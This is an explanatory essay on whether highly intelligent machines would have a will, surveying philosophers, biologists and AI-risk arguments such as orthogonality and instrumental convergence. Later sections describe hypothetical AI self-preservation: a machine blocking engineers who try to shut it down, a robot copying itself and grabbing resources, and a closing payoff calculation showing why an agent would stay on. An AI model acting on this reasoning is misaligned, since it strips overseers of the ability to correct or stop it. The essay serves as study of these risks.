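# Machines with superior intellect and a will of their own, and whether will is a form of processing power

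## What is feared, and four things that will can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that can do tasks that require thought from people, such as playing chess, translating a letter or writing a program. Writers have worried since long before such machines existed that one would become cleverer than any human being, pursue its own ends and treat human ways of life as obsolete. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this worry its best-known modern form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines superintelligence as "intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds" in many general fields. Agar (2016) quotes this definition in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* before arguing that the worry is overblown. AI safety researchers, who study how advanced systems could go wrong, treat the worry as a form of misalignment, which Grey and Segerie (2025) define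 in *The AI Risk Spectrum* as AI systems pursuing goals different from human intentions. They call a risk existential if it destroys humanity or leaves it unable ever to recover its full potential.

In this debate, intelligence means skill at finding ways to achieve goals across many kinds of problem. People also fear that the machine will have goals and stick to them, which is what we ordinarily call having a will. How will relates to intelligence matters in practice because engineers can dependably increase intelligence by adding processing power, the amount of computation a system can do in training or while it works on a task. If will is a form of processing power, or grows out of it, then each larger data centre brings a self-willed machine closer, whether or not anyone wants one.

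Processing power and intelligence are different things. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, points out that very fast calculators have existed for decades and nobody thinks they are intelligent. He credits progress in AI to better theories and algorithms and to greater computing capacity. He concedes a good deal by including capacity, since it is a form of processing power. Grey and Segerie also list computation, along with data and algorithms, as a steady driver of new abilities.

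Most of the systems now at issue are language models: AI systems that engineers train to predict text, and usually train further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Part of the further training works by reward. The system makes an attempt, and a scoring rule or a human judge grades it. The training program then adjusts the numbers inside the system very slightly, so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely, and the cycle repeats an enormous number of times. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, describes software that learned Atari video games in this way, and adds that such an algorithm never gets tired or distracted. The score expresses what the trainers are after. Whether the finished system has a final goal, something it pursues for its own sake and not as a step towards something else, is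 a further question. (Someone who takes a bus to see a friend wants the visit for its own sake and the bus ride only as a step.)

### The fear in five steps

Spelled out, the fear is an argument with five steps, and different evidence bears on each.

1. **A machine surpasses human intellect.** In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers restates the usual ground for this: each generation of machines creates more intelligent machines in turn. For the subject of will, what matters is whether anything besides intellect grows along the way.
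2. **The machine has ends of its own.** This fails if no computation can want anything. If some computations can, it remains to ask whether ends arrive with intelligence or from somewhere else.
3. **It holds to those ends against resistance.** The psychology of human self-control bears on this, and so do measurements of whether more capable AI models try harder and whether their choices fit one stable set of aims.
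4. **It finds human ways of life pointless, or in the way.** "Pointless" is a verdict about value, and a machine would need some standard of value to reach it. "In the way" takes only a conflict over land, energy or control. Whether a very intelligent machine would arrive at either is open to argument.
5. **It can act on that finding.** This depends on what the machine can reach and who can stop it. It also depends on whether people can build the intelligence without the will, in which case there would be no such finding to act on.

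The argument needs all five steps, so a good objection to any one of them defeats it. But the steps may not be independent. If intellect brings ends and tenacity with it, then anyone who accepts step 1 must also accept steps 2 and 3, and can object only to steps 4 and 5.

Agar criticizes Bostrom for this sort of slide. He separates the claim that AI progress is likely to produce a superintelligence with the goal of ending humanity from the claim that, *if* a superintelligence formed that goal, people could do little about it. Bostrom's thought experiments, Agar argues, support the second claim but not the first. They take steps 1 to 4 of the list as given and make step 5 vivid. Wilks similarly objects that Bostrom never explains where a superintelligence would get its final values or why they should be hostile. The point about origins is fair, but the point about hostility is weaker, because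 a machine that finds people in its way need not hate them, much as a person who sprays ants in a kitchen (Agar's comparison) probably does not hate the ants.

### Wanting, choosing, persisting, setting one's own ends

"Will" can mean four things, and much confusion comes from switching between them. *Wanting* is having an aim, so that some outcomes count as better than others. *Choosing* is settling on one action among several. *Persisting*, usually called willpower, is keeping to an aim despite sacrifice, setbacks or temptation. *Setting one's own ends*, or self-direction, is adopting or revising ends instead of only serving those set by others.

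A chess program that never resigns has some of these but not others. It clearly chooses. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, describes the simplest kind of program, which gives numerical weights to such things as pieces won or lost and the mobility of the pieces, then plays the move with the greatest weight. It also persists in a sense, playing on until checkmate even when it is a queen down against a grandmaster. But a human player who fights on in a lost position has to overcome fatigue and embarrassment, whereas the program plays on because its author wrote no instruction for resigning. It behaves as if it wants to win, and philosophers disagree about whether that is enough to count as wanting. It certainly doesn't set its own ends, since it can't decide to prefer draws to wins.

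Now suppose the programmer adds one line that makes the program resign when its estimate of its position drops below some threshold. The program is no longer persistent, but its moves are as good as before. Or suppose the programmer leaves that line out and runs the program on a computer a thousand times faster. The program looks further ahead and plays better chess, but it is just as unlikely to resign. So at least in this small case, extra processing power increases intellect without changing willpower.

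In this artificial case, the parts are easy to separate because a programmer wrote each one independently. In a system that learns its behaviour through training, skill and persistence might well develop from the same process, and only measurement can show whether they do.

Agar makes a similar point with a real machine, Watson, the IBM computer that beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Agar defines agency as the capacity to form plans about the world one represents and to act on them, and holds that it comes in degrees. Watson could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not have planned a trip there. Its human opponents left and made other plans, while someone switched Watson off. Wilks describes Watson as a set of shallow search techniques that was very fast on the buzzer. If he is right, Watson shows that a machine can store a lot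 of knowledge with little agency, but is weaker evidence on whether deep intelligence could also exist with little agency.

### Three positions on where a will comes from

According to one position, *will comes with enough intelligence*. Past some level of ability, a system will have aims and defend them, no matter who built it or why. If so, step 2 of the fear follows from step 1, and the only sure way to avoid a machine with a will of its own is not to build very intelligent ones.

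Others hold that *will is a separate ingredient*. The best-known form of this view is the orthogonality thesis, which claims that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. This view offers only limited reassurance, because a builder could leave will out but could also add it, either deliberately or by accident while training for something else.

The remaining position is that *no computer can have a will*, because whatever looks like wanting or choosing in a machine is really done by the people who made and use it. Anyone who accepts this rejects step 2 as it stands. They may still have reason to worry, because a machine that behaves as if it had goals can do the same damage as one that has them.

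A person could reasonably hold different positions on different parts of will. Persisting might be easy to build and self-direction very hard. Choosing might be ordinary computation, while wanting, in the full sense, might require feelings that no computer has. So "Can a machine have a will?" is a poor question until someone says which part they mean.

### From Butler to Good

Four writers shaped the fear before 1970, and none of them gave the machine a complete will.

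The English writer Samuel Butler, under the name Cellarius, published *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863. The letter is a deadpan application of Darwin's theory of evolution, then new, to machines from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern*. Butler argues that people are breeding their own successors by giving machines a self-regulating power that will be to them what intellect has been to humans. In time humans will be the inferior race, both in power and in "that moral quality of self-control". Butler's machines therefore have something like willpower, but they have no ambition and enjoy "the contentment of a spirit that knows no wants". They come to rule without seizing anything, because people spend more and more of their lives tending them. They treat humans kindly, as humans treat horses and dogs, because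 they need someone to feed and repair them. The letter's admiring tone resembles that of later writers who welcomed machine successors, but it ends by demanding the immediate destruction of every machine. Butler later developed these ideas in the novel *Erewhon*, according to The Press in 1935.

Alan Turing, a mathematician and a founder of computer science, cited *Erewhon* when he took up the theme in 1951. He thought that machines, once they had begun to think, would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes these words in a timeline of early arguments. In a BBC radio talk of 15 May 1951, *Can digital computers think?*, Turing considered keeping machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, and remarked that even then people should feel greatly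 humbled as a species. He expected machines to take control because they would be cleverer, and gave them no motive for doing so. The closest he came to one was in his ideas about training, a recognisable forerunner of training by reward, which the editor's introduction to his *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) sets out. "Pleasure" signals tend to fix a machine's present character, while "pain" signals disrupt it, so that settled features can vary again.

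Fiction went further than the scientists did. Koch retells Fredric Brown's one-page story "Answer" (1954), in which engineers link all the computers in the universe and ask whether there is a God. "Yes, *now* there is a God," the machine replies, and a bolt of lightning kills the man who leaps for the switch. The story gives the machine a will without explaining how it got one.

Wiener, who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, thought that people supply a machine's purpose and do it badly. He reported that checkers programs that re-weighted their own strategy from past games could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Such machines can act faster than anyone can understand what they are doing. A machine running a bottle factory for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned to stop it. A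 machine that had learned war from war games could win by the games' scoring rules and still lose the country. Neither machine would have to want anything to do this harm. Wiener's remedy was to check, before starting such a machine, that its built-in purpose matches what people actually want and is not a "colorful imitation" of it.

One passage in Wiener leans towards the view that will comes with intelligence. He observed that people want a slave to be both clever and obedient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together"; a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a duller Roman master. The analogy assumes what it needs to prove, that cleverness can give wants to something that began with none. The Greek had wants of his own before anyone enslaved him, and his cleverness only helped him satisfy them.

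The British statistician I. J. Good came closest to treating will as a component. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once machines could design better machines. He thought it might end in utopia or in extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) expected useful political advice from machines that were properly "motivated". He answered the objection that machines feel no pleasure or pain by saying that homing missiles already behave as if they were motivated, and that perhaps machines could feel after all. He also allowed that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it enlarge itself instead. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965)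 did not assume that intelligence guaranteed docility. He wrote that a machine that far surpassed every human intellectual activity would be the last invention people need ever make, on condition that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

By late 2026, language models work as agents, which take a task, use software tools and carry out many steps without further help. Grey and Segerie argue that the growth in computation and data that improves a model's coding might also bring deception and goal-directedness, the degree to which a system uses its abilities towards a given goal. They add that a system that writes better code might also write code to copy itself.

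## Can a computation want anything?

The second step of the fear is that the machine has goals of its own. Some computer scientists think the argument fails there, because a computer is not the kind of thing that can want anything. Robin K. Hill, a lecturer in computer science at the University of Wyoming, raised the problem on the blog of Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. She writes that people who expect machines to take over should explain how a want could come to exist inside a computer. Nobody concludes that a printer wants paper when it keeps printing blank pages. Rapid progress doesn't explain it either, because other machines have improved enormously without acquiring a will.

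### Looking for the want in a Turing machine

Hill looks for a want in a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, and is always in one of a finite number of internal states. At each step, a fixed table of transition rules determines, from the current symbol and state, what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next.

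A programmer can easily write a goal into such a machine. The code might contain an expression like Wants(A, P), meaning that agent A wants state of affairs P to hold. Hill doesn't count this, because the programmer has simply assumed the want. She is after whatever *produces* a goal, which she calls a volition, and she tries the places where one might sit:

- *The symbols on the tape.* If the volition is there as data, she says, that begs the question.
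- *The states.* Something must have put that particular state among the machine's states, and the search moves on to whatever did so.
- *The transition rules.* The same goes for these.
- *A random change.* A flipped bit could alter what the machine does, but a volition is deliberate and an accident isn't.
- *The running process.* A belief is true if it fits the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world changes to fit it. Changing the world takes action, so perhaps wanting exists only while a program runs. But on Hill's view a Turing machine defines actions and performs none. If volition is a running process, it is not a Turing machine.

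The search would fail in a brain too. Hunger depends on an arrangement of nerve cells produced by evolution and then by growth in the womb. Nobody chose to be the kind of creature that gets hungry. If a want had to come from an earlier act of will by the same creature, no creature could have had its first want.

Hill's reason for rejecting the running process is true of a computation as a mathematical object, just as it is true that a musical score makes no sound, but it doesn't matter for a physical computer. A physical machine running a program plays chess or books a flight, and most people would look for a want there if there were one. Hill ends by asking whether anyone can isolate "the character of wanting that eludes computation", which assumes that something does elude it.

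Hill quickly dismisses one more candidate, emergent properties, which a whole has although none of its parts do. She says that we project such properties onto the machine from outside. We do project a face onto a cloud, but a traffic jam makes people late whether or not anyone is watching. The jam is also emergent, since no single car is a jam, and a jam can creep backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. So Hill needs a further argument that wanting is like the face rather than the jam.

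*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the computing theory blog Computational Complexity, makes a similar case against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reasons about advanced AI as though it had desires. The post grants that simple instructions can lead to behaviour that nobody can foresee, and cites Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for working out from a program's code what its output will be like. But it warns against treating our failure to understand a program as evidence that the program has desires. That seems right, since we don't fully understand the weather either, and it has no desires. One reader asked in the comments whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computation. If they don't, then computation can give rise to things that at least appear to have desires, so anyone who claims that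 computers cannot want anything has to explain what brains have that computers lack.

### Wants that began with staying alive

One answer is that brains want things because they belong to bodies that have to stay alive. Roy Baumeister, a social psychologist known for research on self-control, argues in a short essay for the website Edge, *Machines Think but Don't Want, and Hence Aren't Dangerous* (2015), that wanting came before thinking. Evolution gave animals desires for things that keep life going, such as food and sex. The agent, the "I" that makes choices, exists because good choices get the animal what it wants. In his account, thinking helps the agent choose, and computer designers have copied only the thinking.

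Baumeister adds that a computer could threaten people only by making choices against its programmer's wishes. It would need something like free will to do that, so it would have to reprogram itself in ways nobody had programmed in advance. He does not see where that ability would come from. He says that if computers did want to survive, they would probably turn against the computer industry, because its newer models make them obsolete.

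This is a plausible story about how wanting arose in animals, but it doesn't show that wanting can arise only this way. Natural selection had no desires, but it produced creatures that do by keeping whatever reproduced. Training by reward similarly keeps whatever scores well, so it might also produce desires. An interest in survival could also follow from a want instead of producing it, because a machine with almost any lasting goal has a reason to stay switched on (an example of instrumental convergence).

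The inference that a machine without wants poses no danger is weaker still. Bugs make programs go against their programmers' wishes every day without any free will, and Wiener's bottle factory ruins its owner by doing exactly what he built it to do.

### Only living things?

Some biologists and philosophers have developed the same intuition into a theory of agency. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) begins with how a cell makes itself. The cell's metabolism produces proteins, fats and nucleic acids. The proteins fold into working shapes only if the fluid inside the cell is closely regulated. A membrane containing transport proteins regulates that fluid, and the metabolism produces both the membrane and its proteins. Biologists call this process, in which each part depends on the others to produce it, autopoiesis, or self-manufacture.

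In Jaeger's view, goals come from this loop. The basic goal of an organism is to keep going, and nobody gave it that goal. A bacterium that swims towards food acts on its own behalf, although it has no thoughts or intentions. An algorithm's goals, by contrast, always trace back to the people who supplied its instructions, data and objectives. He includes language models, whose task he describes as finding patterns in text to complete phrases. He concludes that agency depends on organization and is "not a matter of size or scale", so if he is right, no amount of processing power will give a computer goals of its own.

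He accepts that a program can simulate self-manufacture, but doubts that the simulation would be alive. Engineers deliberately keep software separate from hardware so that one machine can run any program, and running a program does not rebuild the machine. In a cell, by contrast, the genes code for the enzymes that read them.

The geneticist Kevin Mitchell, a guest on Big Biology's *Nothing in biology makes sense except through time* (2023), also holds that agency is a fundamental characteristic of living systems. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) likewise contrasts organisms, which must act and decide from the outset, with artificial systems, which get their goals from people. In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues call agency and cognition "fundamentally not computational".

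López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), who also start from biology, are more cautious about where to draw the line. In *A Matter of Time*, they argue that if agency simply comes with life, nobody has explained how it could emerge gradually from simpler matter. But they also think it a mistake to see an agent wherever an observer can identify a preferred state, because flames, hurricanes and thermostats would then count as agents. On their account, agency begins when a self-maintaining system adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in light of possible futures, which not all self-maintaining systems do.

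The weak point in Jaeger's argument is the claim that an algorithm always acts on behalf of some person. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) notes that a system trained by reward may not take on the reward as its goal. It could instead pursue something that merely went along with high scores during training. That goal would result from training that people set up, but no person would hold it.

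One experiment comes close to adding what Baumeister and Jaeger find missing. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) released six AI agents, running on language models from several companies, onto the internet. Every call to a model drew on the agent's budget, and the researchers treated an empty budget as death. The agents had no assigned task, but they could write, publish, talk to people and to one another, and try to earn money.

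The agents started with a balance of $600. None of them earned enough to keep going, and from 9 May 2026 the researchers paid a basic income of $15 a day. The first money any agent earned was $5, around the 85th day, when a stranger bought a book of its essays. Masumori and colleagues report that a model which competently solves a problem it is given is much weaker at finding and solving the problems that would help it keep going.

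This supports the biological view less than it seems to, because the experiment had no control group and software struggles to make a living on an internet where websites demand phone numbers and proof of being human. The platform's default instructions also said that each agent had no independent goals and must not pursue self-preservation. In late April the researchers replaced this with a description of the agents as artificial life, and unprompted activity then rose steeply. They had changed other things too, and they say they cannot separate the causes. If the new wording was responsible, some of what looked like a drive to live was a model acting out the description it had received.

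### Explaining a machine by its aims

On the opposing view, whether a system wants something depends on its behaviour rather than its parts. We could predict a chess program's moves by tracing the currents in its circuits or studying its code, but it usually works better to suppose that the program wants to win, believes the queen is exposed, and will therefore attack it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires the intentional stance. In his view, anything whose behaviour we can predict richly and usefully in this way is an intentional system, and there is no further fact to discover. He also pointed out that people consist of some hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism, and people want things, so having mindless parts does not rule out wanting.

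The obvious objection is that this makes agency depend on the observer. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) keeps the method but argues that success in explaining a system by its beliefs and desires is only *evidence* that it has them, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. Physicists believe in gravity on similar grounds, because it explains what they see.

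List then sets three conditions for free will, and anything that meets all of them has it. We can apply them to an AI agent that has to get a customer from Oslo to Lisbon by Friday as cheaply as possible.

**Intentional agency** requires a system to act towards goals on the basis of states that work as beliefs and desires. A belief represents how things are (Thursday's flight is full), and a desire represents or ranks outcomes to bring about (the cheaper journey, so long as it arrives by Friday). Critics object that language models contradict themselves when users reword a question, so they may have no stable beliefs. List replies that a system trained only to predict text may still form accurate representations of the world, because these improve its predictions. He cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units inside language models that track places and dates. Their finding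 is decent evidence for something like belief, but much weaker evidence for stable desires.

**Alternative possibilities.** The system must have more than one course of action open to it. Yet if a program is deterministic, the exact state of its circuits settles what it does next. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose the travel program knows of two similar flights and has booked neither. A vast number of exact circuit states fit that description, and some might lead deterministically to a booking with one airline and others to a booking with the other. Both bookings are therefore possible given the higher-level description, even though the exact state allows only one. The objection that this openness only reflects missing detail applies just as well to a person whose brain obeys deterministic laws, so it gives no reason to treat computers differently.

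**Causal control.** The system must act as it does because of its aims. Without the aim, it would not have acted that way, and with the aim, it would have acted the same way in similar circumstances. The travel program's booking should change if someone tells it to prefer the fastest journey, but not if the airline merely redesigns its website. A system could easily meet the first condition and fail the second. Ward points out that language models may change their behaviour for seemingly arbitrary reasons, such as irrelevant features of the prompt.

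These conditions seem far too broad, since a chess computer would meet them, and so would a thermostat, which "chooses" whether to turn on the heating. List excludes both because we can explain them equally well without mentioning choice. For example, we can describe the chess computer as a function that takes each position to the next one. He counts a system as a chooser only when that description is clearly better than the alternatives, and he says this could be true of an AI system too complex to explain in any other practicable way.

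List's view conflicts with the warning in Computational Complexity, and the warning has some force. What is practicable depends on the observer. A far cleverer one might predict a person's every move from the state of their brain, and it would be odd if that person lost their free will as a result. List can say that complexity affects only our evidence for free will, not whether it exists. But then the chess computer might have a very simple kind of choice too, even though we can describe it another way. It seems better to admit that choosing comes in degrees, as List does elsewhere in the paper, and that a chess program has a little of it.

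He also considers the objection that AI systems do nothing until someone prompts them. He compares them to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. He also imagines a military drone with the long-term task of watching a coastline and responding to threats that nobody defined in advance. The drone would act on its own initiative, although it would not have chosen its task.

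### Wanting to want

List's conditions leave out self-direction, the part of will that includes choosing one's own task. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt approached it through second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A smoker who wants a cigarette, for example, may also want to be rid of that want. When someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and he thought such volitions essential to being a person. The travel program prefers cheap flights but has no view on whether that preference is a good one.

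For machines, this test has an advantage over Hill's search because it concerns how wants are arranged rather than where the first one came from. A machine would pass if it could examine one of its aims, judge it inadequate by another standard it held, and change its behavior accordingly. Ward makes this kind of self-reflection a condition of personhood for AI. In January 2025, he knew of no attempt to measure it and thought it unclear whether any existing system did it.

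The agents in *OpenLife* did something resembling a second-order volition. Each had text files describing who it was and how it should act, which it read on waking and could rewrite. After repeated night-time wake-ups used up most of the daily budget, one agent named itself "sami" and rewrote its self-description around a greeting to the next self that would wake. But the researchers had built the system to revise those files, and they don't take the episode as proof of a stable identity. The rewriting would count as a second-order volition only if it expressed a judgement about an aim and the new aim then governed what the agent did, even under pressure to go back.

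A machine that could reconsider its own goals would be harder to plan for, since many arguments about AI risk assume that an agent's goals stay fixed. It might reconsider harmless goals as well as harmful ones. But a machine without this ability would also be reason for fear if it kept a bad goal from its training.

### Three classes of information processing

So far the tests have relied on what a system does and how best to explain it. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, think behaviour can mislead, and look at what happens between input and output. They sort systems into three classes. Leaving out random noise, and writing *I* for the input and *R* for the response:

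- In Class I, *R = αI*. The system passes its input on, scaled up or down, and has no memory. They put a simple thermostat here.
- In Class II, *R = T(I)*. A rule *T* reshapes the input and may draw on a memory of earlier inputs, but the rule itself stays fixed.
- In Class III, *Rₜ = Tₜ(Iₜ)* and *Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)*. After each response the rule itself changes, in a way that depends on that response.

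They propose that only Class III systems can be agents. They illustrate the classes with three simulated devices that receive a regular alternating signal. The thermostat switches instantly between two output levels. A memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has previously received, responds with a lag. Plotting its output against its input traces the same loop repeatedly. The third device is a memristor that also adjusts its own sensitivity based on its recent activity. Its loop drifts because the rule linking input to output is changing.

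That adaptive memristor is a single electrical component. It does not learn, and nobody would say that it wants anything, yet it belongs to Class III. Kagan and colleagues accept this, which is why they call Class III necessary but not sufficient for agency, as oxygen is for fire. Even if every agent must process information in this way, doing so would not be the same as having a will.

The classes do not measure processing power either, so making a system bigger or faster does not move it to a higher class. A fixed rule that runs a billion times a second is still in Class II, and one small adaptive component is in Class III.

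The boundary between Class II and Class III also depends on what the analyst calls the rule and what the analyst calls the memory. Suppose we store the current rule *Tₜ* in the system's memory. The system then follows one fixed instruction, which is to apply whatever rule is in memory and then update the memory using *G*. Described this way, a Class III system is a Class II system with a larger memory. The same ambiguity arises in practice with language models. Engineers usually leave a model's internal numbers unchanged after training, which suggests Class II. But everything the model writes becomes part of its next input and alters how it responds, which looks like Class III. This is awkward for Kagan and colleagues, who reject accounts that make agency depend on the observer's point of view.

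### Behaviour and inner life

Some of these disagreements would remain even if we knew everything that a machine does and would do. Hill asks whether a computer can *really* want something. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks real artificial consciousness is unlikely on the present course, though more plausible if AI becomes more brain-like or life-like. Watching a machine could not settle this, because a system might only appear to be conscious, which Seth expects would also cause ethical problems. The answer matters for how people ought to treat such machines, including whether switching one off could wrong it.

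List deliberately leaves consciousness out of his conditions. He compares AI systems to companies, which can pursue profit and choose between strategies. Economists explain what a company does by its aims, without having to suppose that it feels anything. Jaeger's objection to AI agents is mainly about whose goals they pursue rather than whether they have feelings, since he grants goals to bacteria.

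Other disagreements are about behaviour, which people can investigate by experiment. Experiments can test whether a system still reaches its goal when someone puts an obstacle in the way, whether it follows the goal or the wording of the prompt, whether it finds problems of its own to solve, and whether it ever revises its aims. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) defines agency as the capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents. By that definition, current AI systems already have some agency, and the open questions are how much and of what kind.

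The fear depends only on behaviour of this sort. A machine that manages a power grid might learn to keep its own control systems running. It might block engineers who try to shut it down, and find another way when they block it. It would not help the engineers to learn that the machine feels no desire to stay on, or that its goal came from a training run and not from a struggle to survive. The biological writers could therefore be right about what wanting is, and the danger would be the same. To rule it out, they would have to show that a machine with no life to maintain cannot behave like this.

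## Goals as a separate part, and the drives that follow from them

A machine with no life to maintain might still guard its own control systems, because guarding them helps it do its job. The argument for this starts from the standard model of a rational agent, which economists and AI researchers share. It treats an agent's goals and its reasoning ability as separate parts.

### A planner and its reward

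The model begins with a set of states (the ways the world can be), a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A policy, written π, picks an action for every state the agent might find itself in. Nothing so far makes one policy better than another. For that we need a reward function *R*, which gives each state a number. The value of a policy is the total reward that an agent following it can expect:

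*V(π) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]*

The agent is in state *s₀* now, in *s₁* after one step, and so on. *E* is the average over the possible outcomes, and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A rational agent follows the policy with the highest value.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, write the same sum as a product of two lists, *V(π) = f · r*. The list *f* records how often a policy visits each state, with later visits discounted, and *r* records the reward for each state. An agent can work out *f* from its knowledge of how the world behaves. When it searches for a better policy, it compares the *f* of different policies using the same *r*, which it must have before the search starts because the search doesn't produce it.

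Suppose a robot works in an office building with 20 lamps, ten of them lit. It has ten minutes, and its reward is the number of lamps lit at the end. With little processing power, it can only compare plans two minutes long, long enough to walk to the nearest dark lamp and switch it on. It does this five times and finishes with 15 lamps lit. With a faster computer, it can compare plans ten minutes long. One of these is to walk past all the lamps to a control panel in the basement, eight minutes away, and light all 20 with one lever.

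If the reward is reversed, the robot scores a point for every dark lamp. The slow version switches lamps off and finishes with 15 dark. The fast version walks to the same panel and pushes the lever the other way. Extra computation raises the score from 15 to 20 in both cases, but no amount of it would change whether the robot tries to light lamps or put them out.

In this model, as in the chess program that never resigns, intelligence and goals are easy to separate because a programmer wrote them as separate parts. The model therefore shows that the two can be separate, but not that they are in systems that learn their behaviour through training.

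### Any goal at any level of intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) extended this separation to all possible minds and called the result the orthogonality thesis. The name refers to a graph with intelligence and final goals on perpendicular axes, where nearly every point stands for an agent that could exist. One such agent is brilliant and wants only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build than an agent with human values, because its goal is so simple.

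He finds support in the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. If you know there is water in the next room, you will go there for it only if you want water. If Hume is right, intelligence might lead a machine to certain beliefs about what is good, but those beliefs alone wouldn't motivate it to act on them.

Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire might outweigh them, or a machine might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. A machine might also be so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as a belief or a desire.

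Bostrom can say this because by intelligence he means only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a hedonist who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. This man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit considers him irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, and observes only that the man could still be excellent at planning. Moral realists, who think there are moral facts to discover, may reply that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them and care about them. Nick Land rejects the thesis altogether because he thinks intelligence is itself a kind of will.

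The thesis is only about which minds are logically possible. Bostrom adds that it may still be hard to give a superintelligence the goal we want. The thesis also leaves open which goals engineers are likely to produce, since they choose which goals to try to build in rather than picking at random from all the possible ones.

Bostrom also admits that intelligence and goals are not fully independent. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated motives. A motive may also have to play a part in the agent's decisions to count as its own, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. Finally, an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

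Processing power limits how elaborate a machine's wants can be, but it doesn't supply them. The lamp robot would need more memory to want lamps lit only in rooms where somebody is reading, but adding the memory would not make it want that.

### The same separation as a reason not to worry

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), the psychologist Steven Pinker agrees with Bostrom that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself", and concludes that fears of computers running amok are a waste of emotional energy. He accepts that machines could have motives, since he regards motivation as a kind of feedback and control. But he thinks that people who expect a clever machine to depose its masters are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto it. He argues that megalomaniacs exist because of how natural selection shaped the brains of one primate species, and that a machine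 can be intelligent without resembling them.

Pinker also expects engineers to build in safeguards, as they did with table saws and food processors, and he asks why an intelligent system would want to disable them. He thought there would be plenty of time to get this right because progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow". That forecast now looks wrong, which undermines his confidence in the safeguards, but his point about goals didn't depend on it.

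The evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel (2015) argues in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm* that only things that want to stay alive, or more exactly to reproduce, have self-interest, and that computers don't mind being switched off. This is close to Baumeister's view that wanting came before thinking. Unlike Baumeister, Pagel concedes that machines might become self-interested if they had to compete for electricity or fuel to survive and could change their behaviour. They might then eventually treat people as badly as people treat one another. He thinks this would have nothing to do with their intelligence, and that people would have to start the process. The OpenLife researchers have since tried something very similar, with agents that "died" when their budgets ran out.

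Pinker and Pagel make a good case that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power or a fear of death, but a machine could resist being switched off without either.

### Why a machine might keep itself running

The two lamp robots have opposite goals, yet both head for the same control panel. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that this kind of overlap in behavior is very common and can be dangerous. He argues that, without special precautions, even a robot built to play chess will resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the case for self-protection to the fact that a robot can't play good chess while it is off. Omohundro says some members of his audiences objected angrily to this argument, though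 his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with it.

Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares it to driving, where people have many different destinations but nearly everyone has to stop for fuel.

Suppose a machine receives a payoff of 1 if its task succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the machine keeps running, the task succeeds with probability 0.9. If its operators switch it off, the probability falls to 0.1 rather than 0, because someone might still finish the job another way. Preventing the switch-off reduces the machine's payoff by 0.05.

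- Staying on is worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85.
- Going off is worth 0.1.

So the machine stays on whether its task is curing cancer, playing chess or counting sand, as long as the probabilities and what it loses by staying on are the same.

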